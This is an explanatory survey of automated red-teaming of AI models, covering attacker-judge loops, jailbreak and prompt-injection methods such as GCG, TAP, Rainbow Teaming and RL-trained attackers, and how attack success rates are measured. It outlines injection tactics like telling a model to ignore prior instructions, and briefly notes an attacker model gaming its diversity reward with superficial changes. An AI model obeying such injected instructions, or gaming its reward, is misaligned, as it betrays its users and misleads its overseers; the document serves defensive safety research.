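# Automated red-teaming of AI models with generated multi-turn, multilingual and multimodal attacks

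## What automated red-teaming is and how success is counted

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the practice to the 1960s, when the US military ran Cold War simulations to anticipate Soviet threats. In AI, the weaknesses are mostly things a model will write or do even though its developer has trained it not to. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes red-teaming as probing a language model for harmful outputs, by hand or automatically, and then updating the model to avoid them. The 2023 US executive order on AI defined it more broadly as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system" (quoted in Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming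 for AI Models and Systems*, 2024).

In automated red-teaming, software attacks an AI model or system, called the target. The attacker is the program that writes the attacks, usually a second language model. The judge decides whether an attack succeeded, and can be another model, a simple rule, or a person.

### Why developers hand the work to software

In a 2022 study of human red-teaming, Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic hired 324 testers in the United States, most of them through the online labour market Mechanical Turk, to hold typed conversations with AI assistants and try to make them behave badly. At each turn the tester saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end the tester rated the attempt's success from 0 to 4. The team collected 38,961 attacks and paid the Mechanical Turk workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations. At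 that rate, the whole collection would have cost about $65,000. About 50 of the testers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, so most of the data set reflects the ideas of a small group. The attacks included no images or sound, and testers from one country can reveal little about how a model behaves in the languages of other countries.

Seven months earlier, in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had tried using a model to do the testers' work. They cited Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users provoked into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but missed that one. Perez and colleagues argued that hand-written tests cost too much for anyone to write enough of them, or enough different ones, to catch such oversights.

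The argument has grown stronger because developers now release models often and every new version needs testing again. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) introduces an attacker model that the company trained for internal use. OpenAI says it built the model because existing red-teaming does not scale and because its latest models have already saturated the common robustness tests, scoring so well that the tests no longer separate a strong model from a stronger one.

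People still red-team models too. The security company Gray Swan offered $300,000 in prizes for human attackers in October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*), and Microsoft recruits universities and regional experts for red-teaming (Siva Kumar, 2026, *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*). Human and automated red-teaming often build on each other. For the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 produce many more prompts like the ones human testers had written, according to Ahmad and colleagues.

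### The attack loop

Those human prompts served as seeds. A seed is an existing prompt, harmful request or example used to generate new attacks. Nearly all automated systems share a loop that starts with choosing a seed. The attacker turns the seed into an attack, the system sends the attack to the target, and the judge scores the reply. The system then keeps, changes or discards the attack, and the loop starts again.

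The experiment by Perez and colleagues shows each step in a simple form. The target was a chatbot made from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the attacker was also Gopher. In the first round, the researchers gave the attacker almost no seed. They asked it to continue a list of questions to ask someone, and collected half a million different questions. The chatbot answered them, and a smaller model that the team had trained to recognise offensive text acted as judge. It flagged 18,444 replies (3.7%) as failures, even though nobody had designed the questions to be nasty.

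In later rounds, the researchers used the judge's ratings to improve the attacker. In one variant they added successful questions to the attacker's prompt as examples, favouring those that had drawn the most offensive replies. In another they trained the attacker on the successful questions. The most aggressive variant used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the attacker whenever the judge rated a reply as offensive, and it pushed the share of offensive replies above 40%. But 78% of the questions in that run contained the word "invisible", because the attacker kept repeating one kind of question that worked, about what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. This is called mode collapse. Perez and colleagues could limit it with a penalty for straying too far from the attacker's original way of writing, but this lowered the success rate.

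Current systems run the same loop with improved components. GPT-Red sends a prompt, reads the reply and adjusts, dropping attacks that fail and developing those that work, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026). Some systems now use more than one judge. In *AutoRISE* (2026), three models from different companies score every reply, and an attack counts only if at least two rate it a success. Mode collapse has persisted since the early experiments. Automated attackers often repeat known strategies or produce novel attacks that do not work, according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*. For its Gemini 4 models, Google tried to counter this by rewarding the attacker for new manipulation techniques, as *AutoPI* (2026) notes, but the company has not published figures on how much this increased variety.

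### Jailbreaks, injections and what the attacker can see

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer has trained it to refuse, and the user is the one seeking that help. In a prompt injection, the user may be innocent. Someone else has planted instructions in an email, web page, document or piece of source code, and an AI agent that reads the material follows them. According to Techzine, the agent typically ends up sending sensitive information or running unauthorised commands. A judge scoring a jailbreak has to decide whether the reply is harmful, which is often debatable. For an injection, it can often check a plain fact, such as whether the agent sent the file. The action may be ordinary, but it counts as a failure because the instruction came from a source with no authority to give it.

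Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. White-box attacks require access to the target's internals. The best-known is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which uses the model's parameters to calculate which small changes to a string of text would make a compliant answer more likely, and repeats the calculation hundreds of times. The resulting strings tend to look like gibberish. GCG is slow. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) puts the time for a single attack on a fairly small model at 20 minutes on a data-centre chip. Black-box attacks need only the target's replies, so anyone with access to a chatbot can run them. Perez and colleagues designed their method to work this way. Researchers develop a transfer attack on a model whose internals they can access, then try it on one whose internals they cannot. If it fails, the closed model may be robust, or it may just be different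 from the model used to develop the attack.

Red-teaming methods also differ in whether they use the same attacks on every target. A fixed test set gives every model identical prompts, which makes the results easy to compare. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports results from the data company Scale AI on 1,849 prompts about the misuse of computer security tools. The leading open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) broke the rules 44% of the time, every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%. The gap is large, and it is hard to dismiss because every model got the same prompts. But these results don't show whether the best two would resist an attacker who reads their refusals and tries something else.

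Ganguli and colleagues found this discrepancy. Anthropic's earlier work on fixed tests had shown that a prompt with examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation made a model markedly safer. Against human testers who could adapt, the prompted models were not significantly harder to break than plain ones. But adaptive attacks make it harder to compare models, because each model faces different attacks and can look weaker just because the search against it was luckier or longer. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, treat fixed tests and adaptive search as complements, which seems right, since fixed tests can be used to rank models and adaptive search to find what those tests have missed.

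### The attack success rate

Nearly everyone reports the result as an attack success rate. Mazeika and colleagues define it for a method *g* that tries to draw a harmful behaviour *y* from a target *f*. The method writes *N* attacks, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ. The target's reply to each is *f*(*x*ᵢ), and the judge *c* gives 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c\big(f(x_i),\,y\big)$$

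In its simplest form, attack success rate is the share of attacks that work. Many studies, however, give the attacker several attempts at each harmful request and count the request as one success if any attempt works. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name is therefore misleading, since the rate usually measures the share of the attacker's goals that were reached, not the share of attacks that worked. Unless a study defines it otherwise, attack success rate here means the share of test cases in which the judge counts at least one attack as successful.

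An invented example shows how much the choice matters. An attacker gets five attempts at each of ten test cases, 50 attempts in all, and each test case is a different harmful request. The table gives the number of successful attempts against two targets.

| Test case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
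| Target B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Against each target, 8 of the 50 attempts succeed, a rate of 16% per attempt. But at least one of the five attempts succeeds in five of the ten cases for target A and in only two for target B, so the success rates over five attempts are 50% and 20%. The rate per attempt is useful for measuring how often a given attack succeeds, and the rate over several attempts is useful for assessing the risk from a determined person who will keep trying until something works. The two kinds of rate should not be compared with each other. An attacker that scores 50% over five attempts is not necessarily better than one that scores 16% with a single attempt, because both scores could come from the same attacker, as the results for target A show.

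Some published comparisons ignore differences in how many attempts each attack was given. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a 2023 study in which a new method, which varies the settings a model uses to pick its words, reached a success rate of 89% against GCG's 31% on the same model. The new method drew 392 replies to every request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while GCG drew only one. A request that succeeds once in a hundred tries will almost always succeed at least once in 392, so the two figures are very little evidence of which method is better. A success rate is meaningful only alongside the attacker's budget, meaning the number of queries, turns, retries and restarts allowed.

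The attack success rate also depends on the judge, since different judges reach different verdicts on identical replies. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, found the measure in 66 of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed. A low rate alone doesn't show that a model works well, because a model that refuses everything would score zero. For this reason, Oathout and colleagues also count over-refusal, the refusal of a legitimate request, as a failure.

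### HarmBench, a shared list of harmful behaviours

By early 2024 researchers had published many attack methods, but hardly any two papers tested them the same way. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine different test set-ups. Even the length at which a study cut off the target's replies could change the success rate by up to 30%. In response, they built HarmBench, which many later studies use as a source of seeds or as a test set.

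HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 that combine a request with an image. Each behaviour describes something a model should not do, and the method under test is used to turn that description into an attack. The text behaviours include 200 plain requests, 100 attempts to obtain copyrighted material, and 100 "contextual" requests that come with background information. HarmBench includes the contextual requests because much of what older lists treated as dangerous could be found with a web search. One of the researchers searched Google for answers to 20 behaviours from each of three lists, and found them for about half of those from two earlier lists and for none of HarmBench's contextual ones.

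In each test, the attack method writes prompts for a behaviour, the target answers within a fixed maximum length, and a judge model decides whether the answer shows the behaviour. A clear attempt counts as a success for the attack. For example, the attack succeeds even if the target writes a requested malicious program that does not run, because the test is meant to measure the target's willingness rather than its skill. Mazeika and colleagues set aside 100 behaviours for tuning attacks and defences and kept the other 410 for the final test.

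In HarmBench's first large run, which tested 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences, no attack worked well against every model and no model held up well against every attack. A developer's report that a model resists one attack method is therefore weak evidence that it will resist others. Within a family of models, size made no difference to robustness. HarmBench's list of behaviours has been public since 2024, so a low score today may partly reflect training on those behaviours or similar ones.

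### What each kind of evidence can answer

Studies of generated attacks can answer different questions depending on what they hold constant. Benchmark experiments that reword existing prompts without changing the harmful request can show how much a model's refusals depend on phrasing. Experiments that train or program an attacker can show how much it gains from practice and from the target's earlier replies. Experiments with conversations, other languages, images, audio and video can show whether a model that refuses a request in a single written message also refuses it in these other forms.

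Only training experiments can show whether automated red-teaming makes models safer, and only if they test the model on attacks the researchers kept out of training. Comparisons between human and automated red-teaming can show what each misses. Developers' reports are the only evidence on many deployed products, though outsiders can seldom repeat the tests. Checks on judges and budgets help show whether two success rates measure the same thing. Statistical theory addresses how well a success rate from a few hundred attempts applies to a model that will face millions.

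## Benchmark experiments that build new prompts from existing ones

Public collections hold tens of thousands of harmful requests and known attack techniques, so most automated attackers start by changing old prompts rather than inventing new ones. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the changes help. In one condition, recent models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 received stored test prompts unchanged. In the second, an attacker model adapted the prompts using earlier results. Every model tested both ways failed more often in the second condition. That condition also returned more often to the kinds of risk where it had already found failures, so some of the gain came from the choice of risks to test rather than from better wording.

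### Four ways to use a seed

The simplest method is to give an attacker model a few example prompts and have it generate similar ones. Perez and colleagues, for example, put successful questions back into their attacker's prompt. This method doesn't require knowing why the examples work, but the new prompts tend to resemble them closely.

Fixed rewriting applies the same operation, such as misspelling words, encoding the text or translating it, to every seed prompt. The operation doesn't depend on the target model's replies, so researchers can test every model on the same rewritten prompts.

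Recombination methods store an attack's request separately from the tactic used to present it. Combining 100 requests with 20 tactics gives 2,000 pairs, and an attacker model turns each pair into a prompt.

Refinement starts from a failed attempt and uses the target's reply to improve it. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (Morasso, Hameed and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used version called TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning). In each round, the attacker sees the earlier attempts and their scores and writes several variants of every prompt it holds. A filter removes variants that no longer pursue the original goal. The target answers the rest, a judge scores each answer from 0 to 10, and only the highest-scoring prompts go into the next round. The search ends when an answer scores 10 or the rounds run out. In the paper's experiments, the attacker kept ten prompts and wrote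 three variants of each, for at most 30 queries a round, over up to ten rounds.

Most systems mix these methods. Rainbow Teaming, for instance, uses imitation to carry out its rewrites.

### Fixed rewriting with ARES

*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (Shbita, Hind and colleagues, 2026) used fixed rewriting to test a defence against prompt injection. LLMON is a notation that puts instructions and data in separately labelled blocks. IBM trained two small Granite models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, to carry out only the instruction that a special block points to. The comparison models were the same sizes but conventionally trained.

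IBM's security team attacked all four with a program called ARES. It applied eight strategies to 808 seeds from five data sets, producing about 15,000 prompts, or roughly 19 per seed. The most basic strategy is to ask directly. Others are to append the attacker's instruction to innocent text, tell the model to ignore what came before, or pretend that the earlier task is finished. In the most advanced, an attacker model holds a conversation of up to 20 turns. The team reported the share of attacks that failed, which the table converts into attack success rates.

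| Where the attack enters | 3B, conventional | 3B, LLMON | 8B, conventional | 8B, LLMON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted in data | 97.2% | 15.4% | 99.3% | 20.2% |
| User's own message | 82.4% | 62.9% | 90.8% | 67.3% |
| Conversation | 85.0% | 72.0% | 85.0% | 63.0% |

The defence works far better against planted instructions than against a hostile user, as expected, because the model is supposed to follow a user's requests. On two published injection benchmarks, attacks on the LLMON models succeeded between 0.02% and 5.6% of the time, while ARES attacks with planted instructions succeeded 15% to 20% of the time. A developer who had run only the published benchmarks would have overestimated the models' safety. However, the seeds also differed from those in the benchmarks, so the rewriting may not explain the whole difference.

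The 15,000 prompts come from only 808 seeds, and a model that fails on one version of a seed will often fail on several others, so the prompts are not 15,000 independent tests.

### Rainbow Teaming and its grid

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) uses results to guide the rewriting, whereas ARES fixes in advance how each seed is rewritten. It uses MAP-Elites, a method from evolutionary computing that keeps the best solution found so far for each combination of features. The features are ten risk categories, such as fraud, and ten attack styles, such as role play, which form a grid of 100 cells with one prompt in each.

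The program starts by generating prompts to put in the grid. In each later round, it picks a parent prompt at random and a different cell to aim for, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak. An attacker model rewrites the parent twice, first to fit the new cell's risk category and then to fit its style. If the result is too similar to the parent, the program discards it. Otherwise the target model answers it, and a judge model compares that answer with the target's answer to the prompt already in the cell. The program keeps the prompt that led to the more unsafe answer.

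A three-by-three grid with harmless labels shows the process. Its numbers are invented and stand for how strongly the judge would favour each prompt. The real judge compares two answers at a time and gives no scores.

| Start | Rhyme | Story | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 2 | 5 | empty |
| Trains | 4 | empty | 1 |
| Gardening | 3 | 6 | 2 |

1. The program picks the gardening story (6) as parent and aims for the trains letter (1). The attacker changes the subject to trains and the form to a letter. The new prompt is worth 4, so it replaces the old one.
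2. The program picks the tea story (5) and aims for the empty trains story. The attacker changes one word, and the similarity filter rejects the result. The cell stays empty.
3. The program picks the new trains letter (4) and aims for the empty tea letter. The result is worth 7 and takes the cell. Any prompt that passed the filter would have done so, because the cell had no occupant.
4. The program picks the tea letter (7) and aims for the gardening rhyme (3). The new prompt is worth only 2, and the old one stays.

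| After four rounds | Rhyme | Story | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Trains | 4 | empty | 4 |
| Gardening | 3 | 6 | 2 |

The best prompt in the grid is now the tea letter, which was adapted from a mediocre letter about trains, which was itself adapted from the gardening story. A search that kept only the best prompt would have discarded the train letter. Samvelyan and colleagues tested how much such intermediate prompts matter by running two reduced versions of the method. One wrote every prompt from scratch, and the other changed prompts only within their own cells. Both did worse than the full version against Llama 2 7B.

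After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid drew unsafe answers from Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The rate was 98% for two weaker models, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The search could therefore fill nearly every cell with a working attack, but these rates cover only the prompts kept by the search, not all the prompts it wrote.

Rainbow Teaming's attacker could also choose what to ask for within each risk category. When it was given 100 specific behaviours from a public benchmark, it succeeded on 41 according to one judge and 7 according to another. PAIR, the refinement method that TAP extends, succeeded on 11 and 1 with the same attacker model. Rainbow Teaming did better than PAIR, but a grid full of working prompts does not mean that a model will help with any particular request.

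Prompts that fill the grid for one model don't always work on another. Those evolved against Llama 3 worked 66% of the time on GPT-4o, while those evolved against Mistral 7B worked 1% of the time on Llama 2. Weak prompts can survive when the target model is easy to attack. The researchers also tested the method's value separately by using its output as training data.

Later systems have tried to make the grid less restrictive, since its size limits how many prompts it can hold. *RainbowPlus* (2025) describes one successor that ranks prompts before they enter the grid and another that stores earlier versions. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) drops the grid and groups prompts by how similar their text is.

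### Learning which requests and tactics to combine

A grid of 100 cells is small compared with the material available online. The earlier WildTeaming project collected 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 jailbreak tactics from the internet and combined them at random. Combining one request with two tactics allows more than 8 trillion possibilities. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), Zymet, Luo and colleagues at the bank Capital One asked whether software could learn which combinations to try.

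Their method has to balance repeating what worked against trying something new. It uses Thompson sampling, which is easiest to see in the simpler form that Zhang and colleagues use in CART to choose a risk category. If a category has had *n* tests and *f* failures by the target, the program draws a random number

$$\theta \sim \mathrm{Beta}(f+1,\; n-f+1)$$

and tests the category with the highest draw. A category with 4 failures in 10 tests gives draws that average 0.42 and rarely stray far from it. An untested one can give any number between 0 and 1, so it still gets a turn fairly often.

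Zymet and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict success from the meaning of the request and the tactic, because hardly any combination would come up twice and they could not keep a count for each. In each trial, the program draws 500 random combinations, and the network scores each with some deliberate randomness. An attacker model, Mixtral 8x7B, writes a prompt from the highest-scoring combination. The network then learns from the judge's verdict on the target's reply. The program never reuses a combination that has succeeded, so the network is used to find similar ones.

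The team ran 10,000 trials against each of three targets, using one tactic per prompt. They tested one setting that favours exploration and one that favours exploiting known weaknesses. The table gives the success rate per attempt, followed by the number of different requests among the successful attacks.

| Target | Random combination | Exploring | Exploiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25.2% (2,408) | 36.3% (3,021) | 56.7% (2,613) |
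| Llama 3 70B | 8.8% (864) | 15.5% (1,321) | 45.0% (1,052) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.3% (1,763) | 24.7% (2,240) | 55.8% (1,900) |

Learning clearly outperformed random combination, and the comparison is fair because both methods had the same attacker, judge, raw material and number of attempts. But the exploiting setting's success rate overstates its advantage. Against Llama 3 70B, it had 3,624 more successes than random combination but covered only 188 more requests, because it repeatedly reworded the same ones. The exploring setting had about a third as many successes as the exploiting setting but covered more requests. Exploring is therefore the better setting for a safety team that wants to know what a model will help with, even though its success rate, the usual measure, is lower.

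Adding tactics had a similar effect. With three tactics per prompt instead of one, the exploiting setting had fewer successes against Llama 3.3 70B (3,711 instead of 5,579) but covered more requests (2,725 instead of 1,900).

The network's learning also transferred to other models. After training against Mistral 7B, the exploiting version succeeded 25.4% of the time on Llama 3 70B without further training, almost three times the rate of random combination on the same model.

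The team then tested the method on the 400 text behaviours in HarmBench, with up to 150 attempts at each. It succeeded on all of them against Mistral 7B and on 93.4% against Llama 3 70B. The best rival, AutoDAN-Turbo, succeeded on 97.6% and 67.2%, respectively. Those figures come from an earlier paper rather than a new run, so this comparison is weaker than the one with random combination. AutoDAN-Turbo also had to generate its own tactics, while Zymet and colleagues started with 13,311.

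### Attackers with personas

Refinement methods such as TAP are prone to mode collapse, often settling on role play. Morasso and colleagues, at IBM and Trinity College Dublin, tried to prevent this by giving the attacker several personas, such as a student, a doctor or a criminal. One model invents the personas, and another restates the harmful goal as each persona might put it. Each persona gets cards describing a few attack strategies. The program runs a separate TAP search for every persona and stops when one succeeds.

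The test targeted GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and used 50 harmful goals from an older benchmark. The persona method used six personas with two strategies each. The last two columns of the table show the average number of successful prompts per goal divided by the average number of queries.

| Attacker model | Success, TAP | Success, personas | Queries per goal, TAP | Queries per goal, personas | Successes per 100 queries, TAP | Successes per 100 queries, personas |
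|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.7% | 97.3% | 56 | 90 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 88.7% | 98.7% | 37 | 169 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 41.0% | 98.0% | 69 | 136 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.0% | 100% | 30 | 88 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 69.3% | 99.3% | 53 | 99 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Some of the rise in success comes simply from running six searches instead of one. For Granite 3.3 8B, the extra searches were inefficient, with successes per query falling by more than half. With Llama as attacker, though, the gain is too large to be explained by extra queries. In a further run, the researchers discarded prompts that closely resembled earlier ones, and Llama still succeeded on 94.6% of goals, with an average of 62 queries compared with 56 for TAP.

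The personas may not account for most of the improvement. Adding only the strategy cards to plain TAP raised the attack success rate for Llama by 34.7 points, compared with 39.6 points for the full method. Personas on their own mainly increased the number of working prompts per goal. A team that only wants to know whether a model can be broken could get most of the benefit from a better list of strategies.

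The full method spread its successes over more strategies. On a measure of how unevenly each method used the strategies, where zero is perfectly even, TAP scored 6.38 and the persona method 1.87. GPT-OSS 120B was the target, but it also served as the judge and sorted the prompts by strategy, so its blind spots may have affected both results.

### Counting distinct attacks

According to the paper's abstract, the persona method produces two to six times "more diverse prompts", but that figure is based on the number of successful prompts and does not measure how much they differ.

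One compares the texts. A language model can turn a prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For two prompts with embeddings *u* and *v*, the usual distance is

$$d(u,v)=1-\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

which is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. Averaging over all pairs gives a score for the whole set. *AutoRed* (2025) measures both the distance from each new prompt to its seed and the distances among the new prompts. Both are necessary, since an attacker can move far from every seed and still end up in the same place each time. A cruder measure, Self-BLEU, counts the words that prompts share, and a higher score means more repetition. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), which tests another persona-based attacker, uses it as the main measure of diversity.

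Samvelyan and colleagues used Self-BLEU to check the filter that rejects near-copies. With the filter on, the success rate was 92% and Self-BLEU was 0.42. Without it, success rose to 99% and Self-BLEU to 0.79, because the program had copied a few strong prompts into many cells. The grid looked full either way, and it was impossible to tell from its labels alone that the same attack appeared under different headings.

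Measures of text can also overstate how varied attacks are. Suppose an attacker writes 100 role-play prompts on 100 different subjects. Their embeddings will be far apart because the subjects differ, yet a model that learned to resist role play would stop them all. In Zymet and colleagues' results, the exploring setting's successful attacks on Llama 3 70B used 1,414 different tactic texts, which the researchers' clustering program sorted into nine families, such as fictional framing and obfuscation. The program ignored groups of fewer than 15, so it may have missed some rare tactics, but the number of distinct ideas is still much closer to nine than to 1,414.

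The other approach therefore counts categories. Researchers list techniques and report the share that worked at least once. *AutoPI* does this for prompt injection with 34 techniques divided into 132 finer types. Its attacker writes an injection for each type and then reworks the ones that fail. Against the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B, it found working attacks for more than 90% of the techniques, while none of the three rival attackers got above 65%. AutoPI has an obvious advantage because it builds its attacks from the same list it uses for scoring. To limit this, the researchers labelled every attack by its text, not the technique the attacker intended, and added a comparison of embeddings that does not use the list. They first removed the attacker's goal from each text so that a change of subject would not count as a new technique.

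Searches that find more varied attacks can succeed less often. AutoPI cites an experiment with another system, ASPIRE, where a search that only exploited known weaknesses succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while one that only explored succeeded 40.0% of the time and found 81. *OpenRT* (2026), which ran many attack methods in one framework, found no dependable link between diversity and success rate. A method called Mousetrap succeeded 97.5% of the time against GPT-5.2 with a diversity score of only 0.174, while a more varied tree-search method succeeded 11.0% of the time. Rainbow Teaming scored almost zero for diversity in the same test, which is hard to reconcile with its original results and may reflect OpenRT's version of the method more than the method itself.

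### What the seeds fix in advance

All of these methods inherit something from their starting material. Rainbow Teaming needs no existing prompts, but people choose its risk categories and attack styles beforehand, which Samvelyan and colleagues list as a limitation. Its grid therefore leaves out any category that nobody thought of. Zymet and colleagues' successful requests fell into 14 groups, such as fraud, privacy violations and mental health, all of which matched categories already in the WildTeaming collection. *From Seed to Harvest* (2025), a study of image generators, warns that expanding a narrow set of human prompts may repeat its biases instead of finding new faults.

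Wei and colleagues came closest to testing this directly. Their system searched for six kinds of failure in GPT-OSS-20B, including data leaks and misuse of tools, and found 47 failures covering all six. Without its collection of seeds, it found 28 failures covering four. The seeds did not limit novelty either, since the full system found 12 patterns unlike its seeds or known attacks, compared with 6 for the version without seeds. These are small numbers from one model, and the experiment removed the whole collection at once. A sharper test would remove every seed for one kind of harm and see whether the attacker rediscovered that harm.

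Defenders of grids and recombination can argue that a free search also has blind spots, often worse ones. When Wei and colleagues stopped requiring the search to cover every category, it still found 44 failures, but all in two categories. AutoPI cites a similar result from Google's tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash. An attacker free to choose its technique broke the model in 40% of scenarios within 150 attempts. An attacker restricted to one technique, disguising the planted text as part of the conversation's structure, broke it in 64%. The free attacker could have used that technique too, but did not use it enough. Making an attacker work through a list can therefore uncover weaknesses it would otherwise miss, as can rewarding it for variety during training.

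This reply seems right about known harms and tactics. Recombination also produces pairings that nobody has written down, and a model may refuse a request and a tactic separately but accept them together. The reply is much weaker for harms that nobody has listed. CART does record whether each test replays a seed, adapts one, uses one more loosely or has no seed, so readers can see how many failures came from outside the collection. But these labels describe how the program made each test, not how similar the texts are. A test with no seed may still resemble an old one, and it still belongs to one of 12 risk categories that people chose in advance.

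## Experiments that train or program the attacker

Most of the systems described so far give the attacker model better seeds or reports of its past results, but don't change its weights. Some experiments train those weights on the judge's verdicts. Others leave the weights alone and have a coding agent rewrite the program that produces the attacks. Both kinds of experiment keep the target fixed, whereas self-play systems such as GPT-Red train it too.

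### From a verdict to a change in the weights

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trained attackers at Microsoft with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a form of reinforcement learning that several recent attackers share. The attacker writes a group of attacks for the same harmful request. The target answers each one, and the judge turns each answer into a reward *r*ᵢ. The program then compares each reward with the group's average:

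$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose 4 of 16 attacks succeed and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so each success gets a value of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training then adjusts the weights, which raises the attacker's probability of writing the words in the successful attacks and lowers it for those in the failures. The next round starts with the updated attacker. One safeguard limits how far a single update can shift the probabilities, and another penalises the attacker for drifting from the original model.

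If all 16 attacks fail, every value is zero and the attacker learns nothing, which is a problem early in training against a well-defended target. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore had a judge grade the answers on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a partly helpful answer still gave the attacker some reward. They also rewarded the attacker for pursuing the request and following its assigned strategy.

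Before training, the open-weight model Qwen2.5-14B jailbroke GPT-4.1 with a single message on 33% of HarmBench's plain requests. After training against GPT-4.1, it succeeded on 79.5%. A version of the same model whose safety training the researchers had removed succeeded on only 25.5%, so the gain came from learning how to attack and not just from a greater willingness to attack.

### Why a reward for success narrows the attacks

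The "invisible" questions of Perez and colleagues were an early case of mode collapse. An invented example shows why it happens. An attacker can write only three attacks, A, B and C, which succeed 60%, 50% and 40% of the time, and it starts by using them equally often. Each round multiplies an attack's share by its success rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. This is a crude stand-in for the real weight update.

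| Rounds | A | B | C | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| 10 | 85% | 14% | 1% | 58% |
| 20 | 97% | 3% | 0% | 60% |

B still works half the time, but the attacker has almost stopped using it because always using A gives the highest average reward, however small A's lead over B.

Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, recorded much the same pattern in a real attacker. In each round, Qwen2.5-14B wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful behaviours against a fixed target, Phi-4-mini. It was rewarded only for success. Over 24 rounds, the share of attacks that succeeded on a separate set of behaviours rose from 4% to 67%. The average distance between the embeddings of attacks on the same behaviour had halved by round 12. In the last four rounds, 80% to 92% of attacks began with the same four words. Attacks with that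 opening succeeded 60% of the time in the final six rounds, while the others, which had become rare, still succeeded 47% of the time.

The success rates in the invented example are fixed, but a real attacker gets better at whatever it practises, so the narrowing may have caused some of the 13-point gap rather than resulted from it. Tava ran this condition only once, and the attacks also grew longer, which by itself lowers the distance measure slightly. But the attacks also narrowed when Tava (2026) trained the target alongside the attacker in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, with all three runs losing 37% to 39% of their spread. Requests framed as fiction or hypotheticals rose from 14% to 63% of the successful attacks.

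### Adding a reward for novelty

Suppose the reward in the example is the success rate multiplied by the share of recent attacks that were different. After ten rounds of the success-only reward, A makes up 85% of attacks, so its new reward is 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.09. The reward is 0.50 × 0.86 = 0.43 for B and 0.40 × 0.99 = 0.40 for C, so A now has the lowest reward despite succeeding most often. If training continues with the new reward, the shares settle at about 46%, 35% and 19%, where all three attacks have the same reward. Keeping B and C in use lowers overall success to 53%, compared with 60% for A alone.

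*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) adds a novelty bonus to the reward instead of multiplying the reward by novelty. Its attacker gets extra reward for text that differs from earlier attacks and for keeping its choice of words random. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) trains the attacker to use each attack in proportion to its reward, rather than to maximise the reward. In the example, the three attacks would make up 40%, 33% and 27% of attempts, and the overall success rate would be 51%.

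These methods all depend on how the program measures difference, and an attacker can often earn a novelty reward with superficial changes. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of RL-Hammer, an earlier prompt-injection attacker, found that it satisfied its diversity reward by changing letter case and wording or by putting irrelevant text in front of the same attack. Randomness in word choice is no better as a measure of variety. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two techniques for preserving this randomness. One improved variety slightly but was hard to tune, and the other kept the wording random while the attacker's main strategy stayed the same.

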